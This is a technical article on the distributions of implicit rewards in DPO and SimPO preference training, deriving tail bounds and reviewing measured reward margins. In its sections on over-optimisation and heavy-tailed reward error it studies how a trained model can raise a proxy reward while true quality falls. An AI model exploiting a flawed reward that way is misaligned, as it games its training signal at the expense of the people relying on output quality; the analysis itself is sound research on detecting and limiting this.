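# Implicit reward distributions in direct preference optimisation: heavy tails and over-optimisation in DPO and SimPO

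## What are implicit rewards in DPO and SimPO?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. DPO has no separate reward model. Its reward is implied by the language model's own probabilities, and is high for a response that training has made more likely. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) proposed a variant, simple preference optimisation, whose reward depends only on how likely the response is under the model being trained.

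Both methods need little compute, and DPO spread quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists models trained with DPO or a variant of it, including Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B. Nobody sets the implicit rewards by hand, so their distribution is a by-product of training. Some rewards can become extreme, and it is unclear whether an extreme value indicates a very good response or a fault in the reward.

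### Preference pairs, reward models and the KL penalty

DPO and SimPO train on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Human raters judged the responses in the early datasets. According to Lambert, a strong language model does the rating in most of the popular DPO datasets today.

To turn such comparisons into scores, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response a score r(x, y) and assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

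P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability, so comparisons contain no information about the absolute level of the scores for a prompt. This property makes DPO possible.

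A conventional reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the pairs, which is the same as choosing the scores under which the recorded preferences are most probable. They then train the language model against those scores. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model in training is the policy, written π, and a frozen copy from before this stage is the reference model, π_ref. The standard objective is to choose π so as to maximise

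E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over responses that the policy itself produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of the log-ratio log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The log-ratio measures how much more likely training has made a response, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying that price. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which its developers fitted it, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

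### The derivation of DPO

The objective has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term puts everything under one average, so that the task is to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a normalising constant for each prompt, the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

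The sum runs over every possible response. With its help the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), where

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the optimal policy is the one that minimises the KL term. A KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimal policy is π*. This policy reweights the reference model's probabilities in favour of high-reward responses. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds against the other are e (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference model. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

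As a recipe this is of little use, because nobody can sum over all possible responses to obtain Z(x), and even estimating it is expensive. DPO comes from reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. In a preference pair both responses answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute. Replacing the unknown π* by the policy in training, and fitting by maximum likelihood as for an ordinary reward model, yields the DPO loss:

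L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

Here the average is over the pairs in the dataset, and the policy generates no text during training. The loss has no separate KL term, so the KL penalty enters the loss only through β and the reference probabilities.

The implicit reward in DPO is β times the log-ratio of a response. Any policy is optimal for the reward that its own log-ratios define, so an implicit reward exists at every step of training. It is zero for every response at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this form is fully general. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, since such functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. If the reference model gives every response some probability,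 each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member that is β times a log-ratio.

That member is the one for which Z(x) equals 1. DPO fixes the prompt-only term by requiring the probabilities to sum to one, without using human judgements. This matters when pooling implicit rewards from many prompts, because a reward of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.2 on another does not mean that the raters would have thought the first response better.

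Early experiments suggested that the algebra works in practice. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2-large continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs with various algorithms, DPO obtained the most reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat even a version of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, that had direct access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that DPO still involves reward modelling, and that the implicit reward depends on the quality and coverage of the preference data just as an explicit one would.

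### One pair, worked through

Suppose β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments (except for summarisation, which used 0.5). Before training, the preferred response has probability 0.02 and the rejected one 0.03. After some training, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01 respectively.

The preferred response's log-ratio is log(0.05/0.02) = 0.916, so its implicit reward is 0.092. The rejected response's log-ratio is log(0.01/0.03) = −1.099, so its reward is −0.110. The reward margin, the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's, is 0.20. The logistic function converts this margin to an implied preference probability of 0.55. The loss on the pair has fallen from 0.693, its value when the margin is zero, to 0.598.

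The probability is only 0.55, even though the policy now makes the preferred response five times as likely as the rejected one, because β is small. An implied probability of 0.9 requires a margin of 2.2, and at β = 0.1 the two log-ratios must then differ by 22 nats. The ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion relative to the reference model. This is less extreme than it seems for real text, because a response of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) can reach 22 nats with an average shift of 0.22 nats per token.

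The gradient of the loss also depends on the margin. Each update raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight of β times the logistic factor σ(−margin). This factor starts at 0.5, is 0.45 for the pair above, and shrinks as the margin widens. It is above 0.5 for pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly, so they get more weight.

### The SimPO reward

Meng and colleagues started from a mismatch between how DPO trains a model and how the model generates text. DPO trains on the ratio of the model's probabilities to the reference model's, but the model generates text using only its own probabilities. A preferred response can therefore gain a great deal relative to the reference model and still be less likely than the rejected one. In the UltraFeedback training set, almost half of the pairs for which DPO's reward favoured the preferred response had a lower average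 log-probability per token for that response than for the rejected one.

They proposed to use that average as the reward. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in the response,

r_SimPO(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

With β = 2, a response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8 per token has a SimPO reward of −1.6. The probability of the whole response is e^(−80), or about 2 in 10^35, which is more typical of text than the 0.02 and 0.05 above. A SimPO reward is never positive, because a log-probability is never positive, whereas a DPO reward can have either sign.

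Dividing by the length matters because every additional token lowers the total log-probability. Suppose the rejected response has 60 tokens with an average of −1.0. Its total is −60, against −80 for the preferred response, so it is ahead by 20 nats only because it is shorter. To reverse that order, training would have to inflate the probabilities of long responses. If we use averages instead, the preferred response is already ahead, with a reward of −1.6 against −2.0.

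SimPO's other ingredient is a target margin, γ, by which the preferred response's reward has to exceed the rejected one's before the implied preference probability reaches one half. The loss is

L_SimPO = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)]

In the example, the margin is 0.4. The logistic function would return 0.60 with γ = 0, but it returns 0.35 with γ = 1, so the pair still contributes a large gradient even though the preferred response already has the higher reward. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. In their main experiments, they used γ from 0.3 to 1.6, depending on the model.

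Length normalisation and γ both improved SimPO's win rate in tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The tests used the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 15.1%. Setting γ to zero lowered SimPO's score to 16.8%. Removing length normalisation lowered it to 11.9% and led to long, repetitive output.

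β means different things in DPO and SimPO. In DPO, it sets the strength of the KL penalty in the original objective. In SimPO, it only scales the reward. SimPO's β also multiplies an average over tokens, while DPO's multiplies a sum, so raw rewards from the two methods are not comparable. For a 100-token response, SimPO with β = 2 weights each token's log-probability by 0.02, while DPO with β = 0.1 weights it by 0.1.

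### Doing without the reference model

The immediate advantage of SimPO is that it takes less time and memory to train. On eight H100 processors, Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less run time and 10% less peak memory than for a standard implementation of DPO. They acknowledge that the memory saving depends partly on the implementation, since DPO's reference-model log-probabilities can be computed in advance and stored. The more lasting advantage is that SimPO's reward and the likelihood that guides generation always rank the two responses in a pair in the same order.

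Removing the reference model without other changes causes problems. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how reward models hold up under realistic disturbances, sets π_ref to 1 for DPO-trained models whose reference model is unavailable. The reward then reduces to β times the total log-probability, which brings back the bias against long responses. *ξ-DPO* (2026), a later variant of DPO, argues that simply deleting the reference model in training leaves the preferred and rejected responses out of balance, and that SimPO's γ constrains the gap between them.

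Unlike DPO's implicit reward, SimPO's does not compare a response's probability with its probability before training. A DPO reward of zero means that training has left the response's probability unchanged, but a SimPO reward of −1.6 doesn't show how training changed it, because the response may have had the same reward before training. Ordinary phrasing raises the SimPO reward and rare words lower it, whatever the raters thought of them, so the reward mixes what the model has learned from preferences with how predictable the text was before training.

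SimPO also loses the link to the KL-penalised objective. Its loss does not include the starting model, and Meng and colleagues concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. They did not see this happen with proper tuning. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on preferred responses outside the training set, stayed fairly small, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models. They also question whether staying close to the starting model is always desirable. For the Mistral model, a smaller β gave better win rates despite a larger KL divergence, perhaps because the starting model was weak. In some other settings, such as Llama 3 Instruct, a β as high as 10 worked better. SimPO therefore depends on careful settings to prevent degeneration, and evidence from well-tuned runs cannot show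 what happens when the settings are poor.

### Four quantities with four distributions

"The reward distribution" in DPO can refer to any of four distributions. Some of them may have a heavy tail, meaning one that decays more slowly than every exponential, even if others do not.

The response reward is the implicit reward of a single response, such as the 0.092 and −0.110 above. Its distribution depends on where the responses come from. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the average DPO reward over responses from the reference model is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. The average over responses from the policy is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is positive. A histogram of rewards is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model generated the responses.

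The reward margin is the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses in a pair, and the DPO loss depends only on this margin. Rewards of 0.092 and −0.110 give a margin of 0.20, but so do rewards of −5.00 and −5.20. A modest margin can therefore come from extreme rewards, as happens in likelihood displacement, where the preferred response becomes less likely while the margin grows. The prompt-only term cancels in the margin, so margins are safer to compare across prompts than the rewards of individual responses.

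The token-level reward is the log-ratio of a single token given the tokens before it. Summing these log-ratios over a response and multiplying by β gives the response reward, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Rafailov and colleagues examined token-level rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and the position from entry-level to management. The token-level rewards changed at the false statements and stayed much the same elsewhere, although the training data contained only rankings of whole summaries. Rafailov and colleagues gave only a few illustrative examples and did not measure how often the rewards differ at errors in this way.

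In DPO, large token-level rewards can cancel out or add up when they are summed over a response. At β = 0.1, one token with a log-ratio of −6 lowers the response reward by 0.6, three times the margin in the worked pair. SimPO uses log-probabilities instead of log-ratios and averages them over the response, which reduces the effect of any single token. With β = 2 and 100 tokens, a token with a log-probability of −10 contributes −0.2 to the reward.

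The error in a reward is the difference between the proxy reward, which is being optimised, and the gold reward, a better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for. Measuring this error requires an outside standard as well as the log-probabilities, such as human judgement, a stronger reward model or, in the film-review experiment, the sentiment classifier. Lambert lists several sources of such errors in RLHF, including a reward model that cannot represent the preferences and one that overfits its data. An implicit reward of 0.1 may have a much larger error than a reward of 3, so inferring the tail of the error from the tail of the implicit reward requires a further argument about how the two are related.

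Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward rises while true quality falls. Detecting it requires a gold reward, because the proxy reward alone shows only improvement. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they left open how over-optimisation would appear in a method without an explicit reward model, and asked whether a slight drop in their dialogue model's win rate late in training was an example.

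## Which tails of an implicit reward can be heavy?

The tails of an implicit reward depend on which model generated the responses. Very high DPO rewards are necessarily rare among responses from the reference model, regardless of the training data or the length of training, but very low ones need not be. Among responses from the policy, very low rewards are necessarily rare. Both results hold because a model's probabilities sum to one. SimPO's reward has different limits because it doesn't include a reference model.

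### Heavy, light and sub-Weibull tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a study of KL penalties under flawed rewards, use the standard definition of a heavy tail. A quantity X has a heavy right tail if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

A random variable X has a heavy right tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than every exponential, even a slow one such as e^(−0.001x). The tail is light if some exponential bounds it. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal distributions and power laws have heavy ones. A heavy left tail is defined the same way with −X in place of X, and a distribution can be heavy on one side only. Kwa and colleagues note that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed values is large, the cause is usually one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones.

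The sub-Weibull family puts degrees of heaviness on one scale. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, define a variable as sub-Weibull with parameter θ if, for some scale K,

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(t/K)^θ) for all t ≥ 0

A θ of 2 corresponds to tails like those of a normal distribution and a θ of 1 to exponential tails, while a θ below 1 allows heavy tails. With K = 1 and the factor of 2 left out, the bound on the chance of a value beyond 10 is e^(−100) for θ = 2, 4.5 in 100,000 for θ = 1, and 4.2 in 100 for θ = 0.5. The largest of n values grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), as Zhang and colleagues prove for θ below 1. Increasing n from 10,000 to 100 million doubles log n, which multiplies this limit by 2 if θ = 1 and by 4 if θ = 0.5.

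The sub-Weibull condition only bounds the tails from above, so a normal variable also satisfies it, with θ = 0.5. A power law's tails are too heavy to satisfy it for any θ. The condition also treats both tails alike, which hides the asymmetry of DPO rewards. The terms are easy to confuse because Kwa and colleagues use "subexponential" for a class of heavy-tailed distributions, while Zhang and colleagues use "sub-exponential", with a hyphen, for the light-tailed case θ = 1.

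### Detecting a heavy tail in a sample

A normal Q–Q plot sets the sorted sample against the values of a normal distribution at the same ranks. With the sample on the vertical axis, normal data form a straight line, and an upward bend at the right end indicates a heavier right tail than the normal distribution has. Exponential data also bend upwards, so the bend doesn't show that the tail is heavy in the strict sense. An exponential Q–Q plot is a better test because exponential data form a straight line on it, lighter tails bend downwards, and heavy tails become steeper without limit. A single point far above the line is weak evidence, since the largest value varies a lot between samples. Kwa and colleagues found one such outlier in one of their plots of reward-model scores and judged that plot ambiguous.

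The Hill estimator summarises the tail in a number. Sort the sample so that X₍₁₎ is the largest value, choose how many top values k to use, and compute

H(k) = (1/k) · Σ log(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1, …, k

For a power law, with P(X > x) proportional to x^(−a), the Hill estimator H(k) estimates 1/a. Researchers usually plot H(k) for many values of k and look for a plateau. A plot without a plateau cannot rule out a heavy tail, because lognormal tails and Weibull tails with θ below 1 are also heavy, and for them the estimate drifts towards zero further out in the tail. Kwa and colleagues treat the lack of a plateau as a lack of evidence for a heavy tail, which works for power laws but not for these other tails.

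The Hill estimator is harder to apply to implicit rewards because it depends on where zero is. If the top four values are 16, 8, 4 and 2, then H(3) is 1.39. Adding 10 to each value lowers H(3) to 0.44. DPO sets the zero point for each prompt by convention, so a Hill estimate from pooled prompts depends partly on that choice. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) also warn in *Best-of-Tails* that the estimate can vary widely with fewer than 50 samples.

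In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that top scores are common, which does not imply the unbounded extremes of the standard definition. They study how to choose among several candidate responses to a prompt, using reward-model scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They apply a version of the Hill estimator to the gap between each score and 1, because the scores have no tail beyond 1. In their model, the chance that the gap is at most u is u^(1/κ), and they call a large κ heavy-tailed. With κ = 10, 79% of candidates score within 0.1 of the maximum, compared with about 1 in 10 billion when κ = 0.1.

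### Finitely many strings

Strictly speaking, no reward on text can be heavy-tailed. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window can produce only finitely many strings, so if each has a finite reward, the rewards are bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. They put the number of possible token sequences for their reward models at more than 10^2000, so the tail can end far beyond any value seen in a sample.

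For DPO, we can say where the upper end is. The policy's probability for a response is at most 1, so

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ≤ −β log π_ref(y|x)

If the reference model gives a 100-token response a probability of e^(−80), the DPO reward for that response at β = 0.1 cannot exceed 8. The reward has no lower bound. If training lowers the response's probability to e^(−1000), the reward falls to −92, and at e^(−10000) it falls to −992.

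### The right tail under the reference model

A much stronger limit applies to how often high rewards occur. Fix a prompt and a policy, let the reference model generate a response y, and write w(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the ratio of the two probabilities. The average of this ratio is

E_ref[w] = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1

The reference probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the usual assumption behind this step, that both models give every response nonzero probability. If the reference model rules out some responses, the average may be less than 1 but cannot exceed it, so the argument below still works.

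Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. A quantity that averages 1 can be at least c no more than a fraction 1/c of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. The DPO reward exceeds s exactly when w exceeds e^(s/β), so taking c = e^(s/β) gives

P_ref(r > s) ≤ e^(−s/β)

With β = 0.1 and s = 1, the bound is e^(−10), or 4.5 in 100,000. The probability that the log-ratio exceeds k nats is at most e^(−k), whatever β is. This bound is exponential, so the tail is always light. The bound holds for each prompt separately, so it also holds when prompts are pooled.

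The derivation does not depend on preferences, the loss or the quality of the training, so the bound applies to any pair of language models. The bound can also be nearly exact. Suppose the policy collapses onto one response to which the reference model gave a probability of 4.5 in 100,000. That response has a reward of almost 1, and the reference model produces it almost as often as the bound allows. Every other response has lost nearly all its probability, so the other rewards are very low.

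Kwa and colleagues' theorem on KL penalties assumes a reward with a heavy right tail under the starting model. A DPO reward cannot have such a tail, although the error in the reward might.

### The tails that can still be heavy

Nothing similar limits low rewards under the reference model. A ratio near zero adds almost nothing to the average of w, so many responses can have such ratios without violating the constraint.

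An invented example shows how heavy the left tail can be while the KL divergence stays small. The possible responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the reference model gives response k the probability 1/(k(k+1)), so the chance of drawing response k or a later one is 1/k. The policy multiplies the probability of every response from the second onwards by e^(−k) and gives all the freed probability to response 1, which it then produces about 97% of the time. Under the reference model, the implicit reward has a power-law left tail. At β = 0.1, half of the samples have the highest reward, 0.07, but 1% have a reward of −10 or lower and 0.1% have a reward of −100 or lower. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the divergence that the RLHF objective penalises, is only 0.58 nats because the policy almost never generates the responses it has suppressed.

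For responses from the policy, the two sides change places. The average of 1/w over the policy's own samples is the sum of the reference probabilities, which is again 1. Markov's inequality then gives the mirror bound

P_π(r < −s) ≤ e^(−s/β)

The right tail can be heavy under the policy, and swapping the two models in the example produces such a tail. Any response with reward s is e^(s/β) times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, so rewards near s are more common among the policy's samples by the same factor. Multiplying a light tail by this growing exponential can make it heavy, so the same trained model's implicit reward can have a light right tail on the reference model's samples and a heavy one on the policy's.

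A limit on the KL divergence only loosely constrains the right tail under the policy, because it limits only the average log-ratio. By the mirror bound, negative log-ratios lower that average by at most 1 nat. Positive log-ratios therefore contribute at most KL + 1 to it, and the chance of a log-ratio of k or more is at most (KL + 1)/k. If the KL divergence is 10 nats, up to 11% of the policy's samples could have a log-ratio of 100, which is a reward of 10 at β = 0.1.

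A Rényi divergence puts more weight on large ratios. Zhang and colleagues define the divergence of order α as

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_π[w^(α−1)]

The Rényi divergence D_α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. For α above 1, Markov's inequality applied to w^(α−1) gives P_π(log w ≥ k) ≤ e^(−(α−1)(k − D_α)). A finite Rényi divergence of any order above 1 therefore rules out a heavy right tail, which a finite KL divergence does not. For example, if the divergence of order 2 is 10 nats, the chance of a log-ratio of 100 or more is at most e^(−90). Limiting the order-2 divergence to 10 nats is stricter than limiting the KL divergence to 10 nats, because the Rényi divergence never decreases as α grows.

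### Training responses and margins

Developers usually compute implicit rewards on the responses in a preference dataset, where neither bound holds in general. If another model wrote the responses, some of them may be much more common in the dataset than in the reference model's output. If every response is at most 20 nats likelier under that other model than under the reference model, the bound on high rewards becomes e^20 · e^(−s/β), which at β = 0.1 is below 1 only for rewards above 2. Without a limit on this difference, high rewards have no bound, and low rewards have none even with the limit.

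Generating the dataset with the reference model does not fully solve the problem. In one set-up, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, and a separate ranking model picked the best and the worst. Selection alone is fairly harmless, because with five fresh samples the chance that the chosen one has a reward above 1 is at most five times the original bound, or 23 in 100,000. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities do, so the responses were not exact samples from π_ref.

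Training on the responses matters more, because the derivation assumes that the policy is fixed before the response is drawn, and a trained policy has adapted to the responses in its dataset. If the reference model assigned a response probability e^(−80) and training has raised that probability almost to 1, the response's reward is close to 8. Every preferred response in the dataset could have a reward this high even if fresh samples from the reference model would hardly ever have a reward above 1, so testing the bound requires new samples.

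The reward margin between two reference samples can have heavy tails on both sides, because a very low reward makes the margin large and positive if it belongs to the second response, and large and negative if it belongs to the first. In the numbered example, no single reward exceeds 0.07, but the margin exceeds 10 in just under 1% of pairs and is below −10 equally often. A large margin therefore does not imply that either response has a high reward. The margin between two policy samples can also have heavy tails on both sides, but because of very high rewards.

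### The tails of the SimPO reward

SimPO's reward is never positive, so it has no right tail at all, whoever wrote the response.

The left tail depends on the source of the responses. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so that there are at most V^n responses of length n. If such a response has an average log-probability below −t, its total probability is below e^(−nt). Adding up the probabilities of all such responses gives

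P_π(length n and average log-probability below −t) ≤ V^n · e^(−nt) = (V · e^(−t))^n

Intuitively, the policy cannot often generate text to which it assigns extremely low probability, because there are too few such strings for their probabilities to add up to much. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, t = 12, n = 100 and β = 2, the chance of a 100-token response with a reward below −24 is at most 0.614^100, or about 7 in 10^22.

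The bound is much weaker for short responses, and summing it over all lengths gives V·e^(−t)/(1 − V·e^(−t)) when t is above log V. At t = 20 this is about 2 in 10,000, and each further nat divides it by roughly e. The left tail under the policy is therefore light. But the calculation is of little use for predicting ordinary rewards, because it only covers average log-probabilities below −log V, which is −11.5 for this vocabulary and is what a model would have if it guessed every token uniformly at random.

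The left tail can be heavy for responses that the policy did not generate. A response's total log-probability under the policy is its log-probability under the starting model plus the log-ratio, which can have a heavy left tail, as in the numbered example. Dividing by the length makes the extremes smaller, but dividing by a fixed number cannot make a heavy tail light.

| Responses | DPO right tail | DPO left tail | SimPO right tail | SimPO left tail |
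|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the reference model | Light | Can be heavy | None above 0 | Can be heavy |
| From the policy | Can be heavy | Light | None above 0 | Light |
| From the training data | Can be heavy | Can be heavy | None above 0 | Can be heavy |
| Margin, two reference samples | Can be heavy | Can be heavy | Can be heavy | Can be heavy |
| Margin, two policy samples | Can be heavy | Can be heavy | Light | Light |

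For SimPO, the reference model in the table is the model that training started from. SimPO rewards are never positive, so the margin between two responses can exceed s only if one of them has a reward below −s. This is why margins between policy samples are light-tailed.

### Bounded probability ratios

One condition removes the heavy DPO tails under both models. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call an implicit reward regular if there are constants m and M, with 0 < m ≤ M < ∞, such that

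m ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ M

for essentially all responses that the reference model can generate. The DPO reward then lies between β log m and β log M. The lower constant cuts off the left tail under the reference model, and the upper one cuts off the right tail under the policy. Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when developers remove a single bias, such as a preference for long answers, from a reward. They need regularity so that their results for ordinary, bounded reward models carry over to implicit rewards.

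They point out that the condition holds automatically if the policy is optimal for a bounded reward. Suppose the reward lies between −B and B. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z(x). Both exp(r/β) and Z(x) lie between e^(−B/β) and e^(B/β), so the ratio lies between e^(−2B/β) and e^(2B/β), and the implicit reward lies between −2B and 2B. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio can be as large as e^20, or about 485 million. If a fixed model gives some probability to every one of finitely many strings, suitable constants always exist, so the practical question is how extreme they are.

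Treating the reward as bounded assumes something about preferences. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a finite maximum and minimum for the optimal reward by assuming that the sets of prompts and responses are finite and that preference probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. If raters always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match that preference only with an infinite reward difference. According to Lamparth and colleagues, regularity can fail if the policy collapses onto a few responses or drifts into text unlike the reference model's.

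SimPO does not guarantee regularity, because its loss contains no reference probabilities to restrain the ratio. The Markov bound still applies to log-ratios between a SimPO model and its starting model, so the right tail under the starting model remains light. The loss does not limit the other extremes. The small KL divergence that Meng and colleagues measured for SimPO does not rule out extreme ratios, because it is an average over preferred responses from a held-out set. A few very large or very small ratios could barely change that average, and the set might not include suppressed responses like those in the numbered example.

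## What reward distributions have been observed in training?

Researchers have measured reward margins and token-level rewards, usually on responses from a preference dataset, where both tails of a DPO reward can be heavy. Most plotted these distributions to motivate a change to the training method, so they report density plots and a few percentiles. None of the measurements below includes a fitted tail index, such as a Hill estimate. The token-level data give the best evidence about tail shape, and much of it fits an exponential tail, which is light by the standard definition. Margins are harder to interpret because the plots pool responses of very different lengths and use different units.

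### SimPO margins

DPO margins all start at zero, but SimPO margins are already spread out before training. A wide distribution of SimPO margins therefore does not necessarily come from preference training.

*ξ-DPO* measures this initial spread by dividing the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum, which removes β and keeps the result between −1 and 1. For example, averages of −0.8 for the preferred response and −1.0 for the rejected one give 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. On pairs ranked by a strong reward model, the 95th percentile of this ratio was 0.35 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.28 for Gemma 2 9B Instruct. On pairs from a weaker ranking model, the 99.9th percentile was 0.9 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.45 for Mistral 7B Instruct. The rejected response's average log-probability is about twice as far below zero as the preferred one's at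 a ratio of 0.35, and 19 times as far at 0.9.

The ratio cannot exceed 1, so these percentiles cannot show whether the SimPO margin has a heavy tail. The ratio can also be large when the margin is modest. For example, average log-probabilities of −0.05 and −0.95 give a ratio of 0.9, but a SimPO margin of only 1.8 when β = 2.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, plotted SimPO margins for a Mistral model on UltraFeedback Binarized, a set of preference pairs derived from about 64,000 prompts. The mean margin was 0.18. A tenth were below −0.37 and a tenth were above 0.84, but the axis for the full distribution runs to about ±20.

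Sun and colleagues do not state whether they computed these margins before or after training. If the distribution is roughly normal between the two percentiles, about a third of the margins are negative, so the model ranks only about two thirds of the pairs correctly. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B Instruct with SimPO, and the trained model ranked 82% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly. This suggests that the plotted margins come from an untrained or lightly trained model, but the evidence is weak because the pairs and settings may differ. Sun and colleagues also used a target margin of only 0.15 for Mistral in their own method, and a target that low could leave margins small even after training.

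Judging by the plot's axis, which plotting software normally fits to the data, some of the margins are probably larger than 10 in absolute value. A normal distribution with the same two percentiles has a standard deviation of 0.47, so the largest of 64,000 margins would be about 2 from the centre. With exponential tails on both sides, it would be about 4. If some margins do exceed 10, the tails are much heavier than the middle of the distribution would suggest.

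Very short responses could explain this. At β = 2.5, the value that Sun and colleagues used for Mistral in their own method, a margin of 20 requires the two average log-probabilities to differ by 8 nats per token. A difference that large is hard to reach over hundreds of tokens of ordinary text, but a one-word answer to which the model assigns low probability can easily produce it, because there are no other tokens to bring the average back towards normal. The extreme margins may come from a small group of pairs with short responses, while the margins between long responses have light tails. Plotting the margins separately by response length would test this.

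Meng and colleagues trained their Mistral-Base model with several values of the target margin γ. They plotted the distributions of the reward margin and of the average log-probability of the preferred responses, which is the SimPO response reward without the factor β. A larger γ flattened both distributions and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses. As γ increased, the reward ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but the quality of the model's output eventually declined. They suggest that a high γ makes the reward a better approximation of the true rewards but leaves the model's probabilities less well calibrated.

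A flatter distribution is wider, but its tails are not necessarily heavier relative to its spread. If training doubled every margin, the peak of the distribution would be half as high and every percentile would be twice as far from zero, but the tails would decay in the same way relative to the spread. One measure of tail weight that does not depend on width is the distance from the centre to the 99.9th percentile divided by the distance from the centre to the 90th. This ratio is 2.4 for a normal distribution and 3.9 for one with exponential tails. It cannot be calculated from either source, because Sun and colleagues give the 10th and 90th percentiles but none further out, and *ξ-DPO* gives a single percentile for each dataset.

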